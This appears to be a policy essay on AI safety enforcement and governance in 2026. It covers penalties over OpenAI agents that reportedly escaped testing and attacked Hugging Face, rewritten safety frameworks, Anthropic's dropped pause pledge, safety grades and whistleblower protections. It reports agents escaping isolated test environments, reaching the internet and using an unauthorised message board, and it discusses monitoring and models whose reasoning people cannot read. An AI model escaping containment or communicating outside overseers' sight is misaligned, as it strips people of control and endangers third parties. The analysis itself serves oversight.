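Only the European fine is large enough to affect a launch decision. A company that gained an extra month of sales by releasing a model without the required report would earn more than $3 billion in that month. If it cared only about profit, it would ignore a $1 million penalty and might even accept the maximum European fine, though it would also have to consider the Commission's power to withdraw the model.

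But the $200,000 figure could be far too low, because it assumes that a court would count each loss of control as one violation. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the attackers carried out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face. If each action were a violation, the maximum would be $44 million per defendant, or nearly ten hours of revenue. The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements by how many people they reached. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson this way over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

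Damages for a very large accident could exceed what a company is able to pay. The non-profits' complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Once the damages are more than the company can pay, the threat of a lawsuit no longer grows with the harm. Financial penalties therefore deter the worst accidents least, and the law has to prevent them in some other way.

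### Why a court order may matter more

California is asking the court to make OpenAI pay and to issue an injunction ordering it to change how it works. The injunction could require OpenAI to monitor every test of a model that can hack, prove before each test that the environment is isolated, and report each escape to the state. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, and the judge can keep increasing the penalty until it complies.

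OpenAI introduced much of this after July, but it can drop its own policies at any time. It estimates that monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. At that rate, OpenAI spends about $200 million on monitoring for every $1 billion it spends running the monitored models, which is a thousand times the $200,000 in the table. An injunction's main financial effect would be to stop OpenAI from saving that money when a launch is late.

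Even before a judgment, the state could use the lawsuit to learn who approved the restart of tests on 7 July and what that person knew, because each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. No outside evaluator has been able to establish this. Some of the evidence would probably become public, as it did when Elon Musk sued OpenAI.

California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. But an unreleased model has no customers, so the state would have to show how careless testing of it helped OpenAI sell something else.

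Injunctions have weaknesses. A case could last for years, and by then developers may be using methods that the order doesn't mention. Judges also know less about AI than the companies do. A sensible order would specify results, such as detecting an AI system's escape within a fixed time, and appoint an independent expert to check them. An order that listed particular monitoring tools would be easier to enforce at first but would soon be out of date.

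### The case against more regulation

The economic objection to regulation is that it could drive AI companies out of California, and the state could then lose both their money and its influence over them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. This helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. However, moving an office wouldn't free a developer from the laws of the states and countries where it does business, and Californian companies have kept growing since SB 53 came into force.

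Altman and Jakub Pachocki, two of OpenAI's leaders, wrote that society becomes safer by spreading AI widely and building up "resilience", its ability to withstand and recover from harm. They compared this with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. The argument has some merit, since more defenders with good AI tools should find more software flaws. But seat belts became universal largely because governments required them. The attack on Hugging Face also began in a laboratory, with models the public could not use, so wider public access to AI would not have made OpenAI's tests more secure.

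The three state laws share most of their definitions, and a developer can satisfy all their deadlines by meeting the shortest one. Illinois and California have also stopped cities and counties from adding their own rules. For now, this makes many companies' worry about what Levi and colleagues call a "patchwork" of state laws less serious than it sounds. It would become serious if states imposed incompatible requirements, such as different tests for the same danger.

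The best argument against this kind of enforcement is that companies may search less thoroughly for incidents, or keep fewer records of them, if each one can become a violation. OpenAI looked for cases in which it had lost control of its agents and told the attorney general about them, and "80" then became the most quoted number in the suit against it. A rival that had looked less carefully would have had fewer incidents to report.

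Lawmakers can address this while keeping penalties. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can avoid certain punishments. A similar rule for AI could reduce the penalty when a developer finds and reports an incident quickly, and keep the largest fines for developers that hide incidents or never look for them. Companies would then have a financial reason to search their logs. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has such a rule, although under both laws the size of a penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

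## Do companies keep the safety commitments they publish?

A published safety commitment can fail because the company breaks it, rewrites it before having to keep it, or words it so loosely that nothing could break it. State laws that penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework achieve little in the last two cases. The best evidence is about rewriting. In a study of 12 revisions to developers' frameworks, three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, and most developers' own summaries left out much of what had changed.

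### Broken, rewritten or too vague to break

Outsiders can easily tell when a company breaks a promise to do something publicly. For example, anyone could see that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card. Promises about work inside the company are much harder to check. The public learned that OpenAI's Superalignment team hadn't received the computing power it was promised only because people who knew about it talked. Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators was easier to check because the evaluators' terms became public.

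A company may also confirm a breach without telling the public. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), employees can report suspected breaches anonymously. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell its board, but it only "may" tell the public. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review could reveal a missing risk report, but it doesn't cover whether the decisions were good. Breaking the policy might not break the law, because Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and deals with California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework.

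Anyone can detect a rewrite by comparing the old and new documents, but few people do, and the old one may be hard to find. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta deleted a few words from its framework, which then no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones available. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework from the site that hosts it, so outsiders can't check its published list of changes against them.

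Breaches of vague commitments are the hardest to detect because outsiders have nothing specific to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. He may well mean it, but only Anthropic's leaders know what they believe, so nobody else could show that they had broken this promise.

A rewrite can also make a clear promise vague. Until June 2026, xAI's standard for releasing a model was that it should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. This was very lax, but outsiders could run the test to check whether xAI met it. xAI replaced this standard with general criteria for deciding whether risks are acceptable. Google DeepMind similarly removed the example of a doubling in speed from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, leaving only "substantially accelerating",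 in an update that it said "sharpened" its definitions.

### How much of a revision do companies announce?

Louis Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 published versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks, along with the companies' own accounts of what they had changed. Seven of the developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, including new ones.

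A change was material if it altered what the commitment covered, the threshold that triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would happen as a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force isn't.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. These are typical cases:

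| What the company changed | What its account told readers | Zhu's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meta had ruled out releasing "high" risk models, but now allows it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | The measure changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Announced |
| Microsoft had promised to discuss improving its framework every six months, but now promises this at least every twelve | It was "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
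| OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access, but now has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation | Nothing | Silent |

Zhu calculated two "silent revision rates", which differ in how they treat partly announced changes:

strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

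Suppose a company makes 20 material changes, of which it announces 8, partly announces 6 and doesn't mention 6. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is (6 + 6) / 20, or 60%. The lenient rate is 6 / 20, or 30%.

The real results were very similar. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so eight pairs remained, with 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. For about a third of the changes, the company mentioned the general subject but didn't say what had happened to the commitment. The strict rate ranged from 48% for one of Google DeepMind's revisions to 86% for Microsoft's.

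Across all 12 pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks as a whole became weaker. Counting every new commitment as a strengthening would lower the share to about 48%. That would be too generous, since a new commitment can be trivial, but a company that drops three old promises and adds five good ones may have improved its framework.

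Developers were also less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. Under the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention what a change was about in either case, but less likely to make clear whether the commitment had become weaker or stronger when they had weakened it. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to hide anything, because the people who write these summaries may prefer to describe what they have added.

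### How reliable is the silent revision study?

Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and also ran the reliability checks. Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, reviewed the disputed cases, but nobody else coded the changes independently. Because the study covers Anthropic, using its models creates a possible conflict of interest, though the results are not flattering to the company.

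The hardest judgement was whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments and agreed with Zhu almost completely about which changes were material. Agreement on how far the company had announced them was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The differences had a modest effect on the strict rate for the sample, which was 52% and 55% using the two models' codes and 58% using Zhu's.

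The lenient rate is less reliable than the strict one. It was 53% until Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and reclassified many silent changes as partly announced, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates also depend on how finely the documents are divided. If each section of a framework counts as one unit, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Zhu had no comparable figures from other industries, so it is unclear whether AI developers are unusually bad at announcing changes.

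The basic finding probably holds despite all this, since every version of the strict rate is close to half or higher. It also shows a gap in the law, because a company can publish a thoughtful explanation that omits half the changes and still satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a materially changed framework with a justification, and the EU's code requires a note of how and why the framework changed.

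Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to their policies, along with its direction. The easiest partial solution is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy, the redline showed all five material changes, but the written summaries did not fully identify two of them. Readers would still benefit from a list, because a redline gives a dropped safeguard the same prominence as a punctuation fix.

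### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing what changed in five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not in the most important one, version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the scaling of its models or delaying their release whenever it couldn't meet its own safety procedures. In version 2.2, from 2025, it promised not to train models capable enough to need its higher security standard until that standard was in place, and to pause if a model turned out to be that capable partway through training. These promises applied regardless of what other companies did.

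Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made the promise to delay depend on competitors and limited it to "highly capable" models, which at the time meant models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic loses its lead |
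| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it is safe | The same | Delay until Anthropic's precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A close rival can't make such an argument | The same | No promise to delay |

The last row matters most. If Anthropic and two rivals are a few months apart and one rival is careless, Anthropic has no significant lead and not all its rivals have strong precautions, so it has promised nothing for this case. The case is plausible because *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

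Anthropic said it made the change because a company can't make AI safe by stopping development alone. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do.

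It also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The Trust therefore has a direct say in the decisions where competition is most likely to distort Anthropic's judgement.

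Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Karnofsky is right about the small print, but Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals carried on, had "not yet arisen". It dropped its promise to pause because that situation looked likely. This was more honest than keeping a promise it expected to break, but it also removed most of the promise's value, because a pledge to pause is most useful when competitors won't. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of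 AI, accused leading developers of moving the goalposts and urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

Anthropic announced the end of the pause pledge openly and at length, but was less open about the rest of the revision. Zhu counted 86 material changes and found that Anthropic didn't mention 58 of them by a strict measure, or 27 by a lenient one. For example, Anthropic's announcement didn't mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

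### Did later versions restore the pledge?

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026 without restoring the pledge:

- In version 3.1, Anthropic explained that it might pause in other circumstances too. The current wording is that it would "strongly consider" doing so, which it could honour by holding a meeting. Anthropic described the revision as mostly clarification, but Zhu classed four of its five material changes as weakenings.
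- Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave it the power to approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.
- Version 3.4 changed the definition of a highly capable model again. AI could now speed up research dramatically without meeting it, if other factors kept the overall pace of progress steady. The definition would still apply if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

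Anthropic has told investors that it may be about to meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration, which determines when the remaining promises to delay apply.

Anthropic also has public goals that it calls "not hard commitments", some of which are more precise than its commitments. In February it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build a system at least as good at finding ways round its chemical and biological safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it succeeded on 6 October. Anthropic set the test and judged the result itself, but outsiders could at least have noticed if the deadline had passed without a result.

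In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. The company's policy no longer requires such a delay. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, unlike most of the summer's pauses. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused general releases of new advanced models. It will wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research future ones.

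*Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to continue. The article still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

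The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's current leaders will give up some time for safety. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if a rival were about to overtake them, and a future chief executive could reverse the approach without breaking any promise. Amodei hopes to "formalize" the new measures over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date, which would be a natural place to commit to the 14-day wait.

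### What can a safety grade measure?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known attempt to compare companies' overall safety efforts. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using 37 indicators in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Most of the evidence was public. The institute also sent the companies a survey, and five responded.

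Seven outside experts then graded each company in each category from A to F, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
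| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, but OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02. OpenAI did worse than in the previous edition, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use.

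Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling much more capable systems, was the weakest category, with no company scoring above a D+. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

The panel's opinions affect the results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Less worried reviewers might have given higher marks, especially for existential safety. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that, like Mistral, publish their models' weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means all seven agreed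 or some gave a B and others a D.

Even so, the index is useful for comparing what companies publish. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is too large for the choice of weights to explain. The grades may also encourage companies to disclose more. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies at first had little or no interest in taking part in the survey.

The index is much worse at measuring whether companies do what they say. Anthropic came first in safety frameworks even though the reviewers wanted it to reverse its most important rewrite. OpenAI came first in risk assessment, although its agents were already using an unauthorised message board and some had reached the internet by the time the institute stopped collecting evidence. The public didn't yet know about this, so the reviewers could not have marked the company down for it.

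A record of individual commitments would be a better test of whether companies keep them. It would give each commitment's exact wording and date, and mark it as kept, broken, rewritten or impossible to check. Outsiders could compile much of this from public documents, as Zhu did for rewritten commitments. Finding broken ones would require evaluators with access to the company's records, or employees willing to talk.

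## Can employees raise safety concerns without losing their jobs?

Employees can know about a safety problem months before any outsider does. Well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep releases on schedule. Twenty House Democrats described this exchange, citing The New York Times, in a letter to Sam Altman on 29 October 2026, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They complained that OpenAI had omitted the warnings from its August reply to an earlier letter from their leader, Greg Casar.

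System cards and risk reports don't contain disagreements like this one. An outside evaluator with the right logs could have found that nobody was monitoring the tests, but it took an employee to reveal that executives had heard the objection and carried on. Staff also see odd training results while there is still time to act on them. The law now protects some people who report such things, but it doesn't cover every employee, every danger or everyone they might tell.

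### Where can an employee take a concern?

| Channel | What the recipient can do | What protects the employee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Fix the problem or stop the work the same day | Company policy; SB 53 for some staff and some dangers | The manager may be responsible for the deadline |
| Board committee | Demand evidence and, at OpenAI, halt a release | Company policy; SB 53 if the directors have authority over the employee | Directors get much of their information from management |
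| Anonymous line | Start an investigation | Anonymity; SB 53 requires large developers to have one | In a small team, the details may identify the person |
| Regulator | Demand records or sue | SB 53; in Europe, the EU's whistleblower directive | Many worrying events break no law |
| Outside evaluator | Check the claim against the company's records | Whatever the company and the evaluator have agreed | SB 53 does not list evaluators as recipients |
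| Press | Create public pressure quickly | Mostly the journalist's promise not to name a source | Sharing company secrets is a normal ground for dismissal |

Most people would sensibly start with a manager, as the two OpenAI employees did when they went to executives. Going further up can be risky. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024. He says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board, and thezvi finds his account credible. OpenAI accused him of a leak, but he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

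### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegal. In a *Letter to OpenAI* from Senator Schatz's office, senators asked whether OpenAI followed the non-retaliation rules it imposed on its own suppliers.

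Former employees can now criticise OpenAI, but they still can't reveal its confidential information, which is often the evidence they need to be convincing. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details of what had gone wrong.

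### What does the law protect?

SB 53 covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. It also may not use a contract to stop them from reporting. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

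Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously, and must send them monthly updates on the investigation and inform directors about the reports at least quarterly. The monthly updates make it harder for a company to ignore a report.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects. "Illusion" is too strong, but the narrowing matters. An engineer who runs an internal service might be the first to notice that agents are using it as a message board, but fall outside the protected group because she has no formal responsibility for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law would protect her only if she reported a breach of the law.

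SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers that don't break the law, but only if those dangers meet its high bar for a catastrophic risk. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without hurting anyone. To be protected, an employee who reported this to the attorney general would have had to argue that it posed a specific danger of a catastrophe. Safety staff most need to report problems early, when the danger is hardest to prove.

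Proving why a company dismissed someone is also difficult. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost no one can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. SB 53 makes this easier for the people it covers. Once they show that their report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But a worry about children using a chatbot would rarely count as the kind of catastrophic risk the law covers.

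The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. In some cases it also protects people who go to the press, for example when the public is in imminent danger. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but not to those who raise concerns about something legal. A researcher employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use the directive against an American employer.

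A bill in Congress would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had pressed OpenAI over its agreements in 2024, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November.

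Another federal proposal could weaken protection for employees who raise concerns. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a package that would, for at least three years, override state laws on how developers build models. It is unclear whether SB 53's employee protections, which are part of California's labour code, would remain in force.

Federal securities law protects employees of listed companies who report that their employer has misled shareholders. Anthropic listed in November, so this protection should now cover an employee who reports what they believe is a false statement about safety in the company's prospectus.

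### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni believe their safety advocacy was the real reason, and Wang says the company's explanations don't make sense.

The background was a disagreement about new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning for people to read. Some staff at AI companies discussed these designs during the summer. Balesni argued inside OpenAI that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He told The Wall Street Journal that he discussed this with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI authorised him to speak about it to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets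 before sharing his proposal. Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt, because METR had hired Greenblatt to help examine the Hugging Face attack.

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. They deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

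Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, and wrote that "talking to METR was my job", as The Indian Express (2026) reports.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking.
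- Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She told Financial Express' readers, through a post it quotes, that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved app, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said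 the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox itself. OpenAI denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns.

The researchers sent their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies on 8 October. They urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with their counterparts elsewhere. OpenAI said it agreed with all of this, but that doesn't help to establish why it fired the researchers.

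OpenAI hasn't published what information the three mishandled, which rules they broke or what evidence it found. The researchers say they have never received a written explanation of what they mishandled. Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. As members of the minority party, they couldn't compel the company to answer.

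Some of the public evidence fits either account. Korbak had written openly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. So OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of criticism, though it may have become less tolerant after a difficult summer. Deleting the messages hurt both sides, since they could have helped to show whether the researchers had leaked anything.

The two explanations also overlap, because a conversation about whether a new design makes models harder to monitor is safety advocacy, but the design may be one of the company's most valuable secrets. Balesni later said part of him hoped the cause was a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

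### What happens to staff who deal with outside evaluators?

If the three researchers are right, their former colleagues have good reason to be afraid of talking to evaluators. They have less to fear if OpenAI is right, but they can't tell how much less because they don't know what the researchers did. Either way, a cautious engineer will answer an evaluator's questions briefly and won't mention an alert that she thinks her manager ignored.

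Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He is not neutral, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff, but his claim is plausible. Such fear would make OpenAI look safer than it is, because an evaluator who hears few complaints might conclude that there are few problems.

Clear written rules would help whichever account is true. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. When Anthropic let METR in, it gave staff a fairly simple rule to share information except in listed categories such as model architectures. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research clearly states that Apollo may talk freely only to approved employees, but this leaves out most of the company. A better rule would also name the apps staff may use and designate someone who can approve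 a conversation in writing, so that employees could show the approval if the company later objected.

Employees who are afraid to talk to evaluators may also turn to reporters. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes a November Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, in which OpenAI and Anthropic employees worried that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to control. Some employees were clearly still willing to talk after the dismissals. But METR could check a claim like this against internal records under an agreement that protects trade secrets, which a newspaper usually can't do.

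### Do letters and resignations change anything?

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, staff at leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. It launched with more than 1,100 signatories. Wang later put the number at 1,386, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers. Employees who speak out in a large group are safer than a lone critic, because a company can't easily fire so many of its staff.

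Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in early September, days after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack alarmed him. He warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity.

The letter and the resignation probably helped make the idea of a slowdown respectable. Within two months, Dario Amodei and Altman were using the letter's terms and had promised to embed evaluators in their companies. However, the attack and METR's report were putting pressure on them at the same time, so we can't tell how much the employees contributed. President Trump rejected a slowdown, so the signatories didn't get what they had asked for.

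Resigning weakens safety inside the company by removing someone likely to object next time. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. The public learned a lot about the company's priorities from their departures, but OpenAI still closed the Superalignment team.

The clearest success for collective action by employees at any of these companies was the 2023 revolt that brought Altman back to OpenAI, though Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Jan Leike apparently didn't sign the staff letter. Employees can evidently overturn a decision within days if nearly all of them agree, but the decision they overturned was made by the board that was supposed to check management.

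Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that safety-minded staff should organise, and describes the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that already supports them. American labour law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a formal union. A company can't legally fire them for planning demands, or for striking over issues such as whistleblower protection or the staffing of safety teams. A strike over a public danger unrelated to working conditions would not be protected. The law also excludes supervisors, who probably include many senior researchers.

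The essay's main argument is that top researchers are so hard to replace that they barely need legal protection. The October dismissals cast doubt on this, because OpenAI was willing to lose three prominent safety researchers in one afternoon. It would find it much harder, though, to dismiss 50 of the people training its next model.
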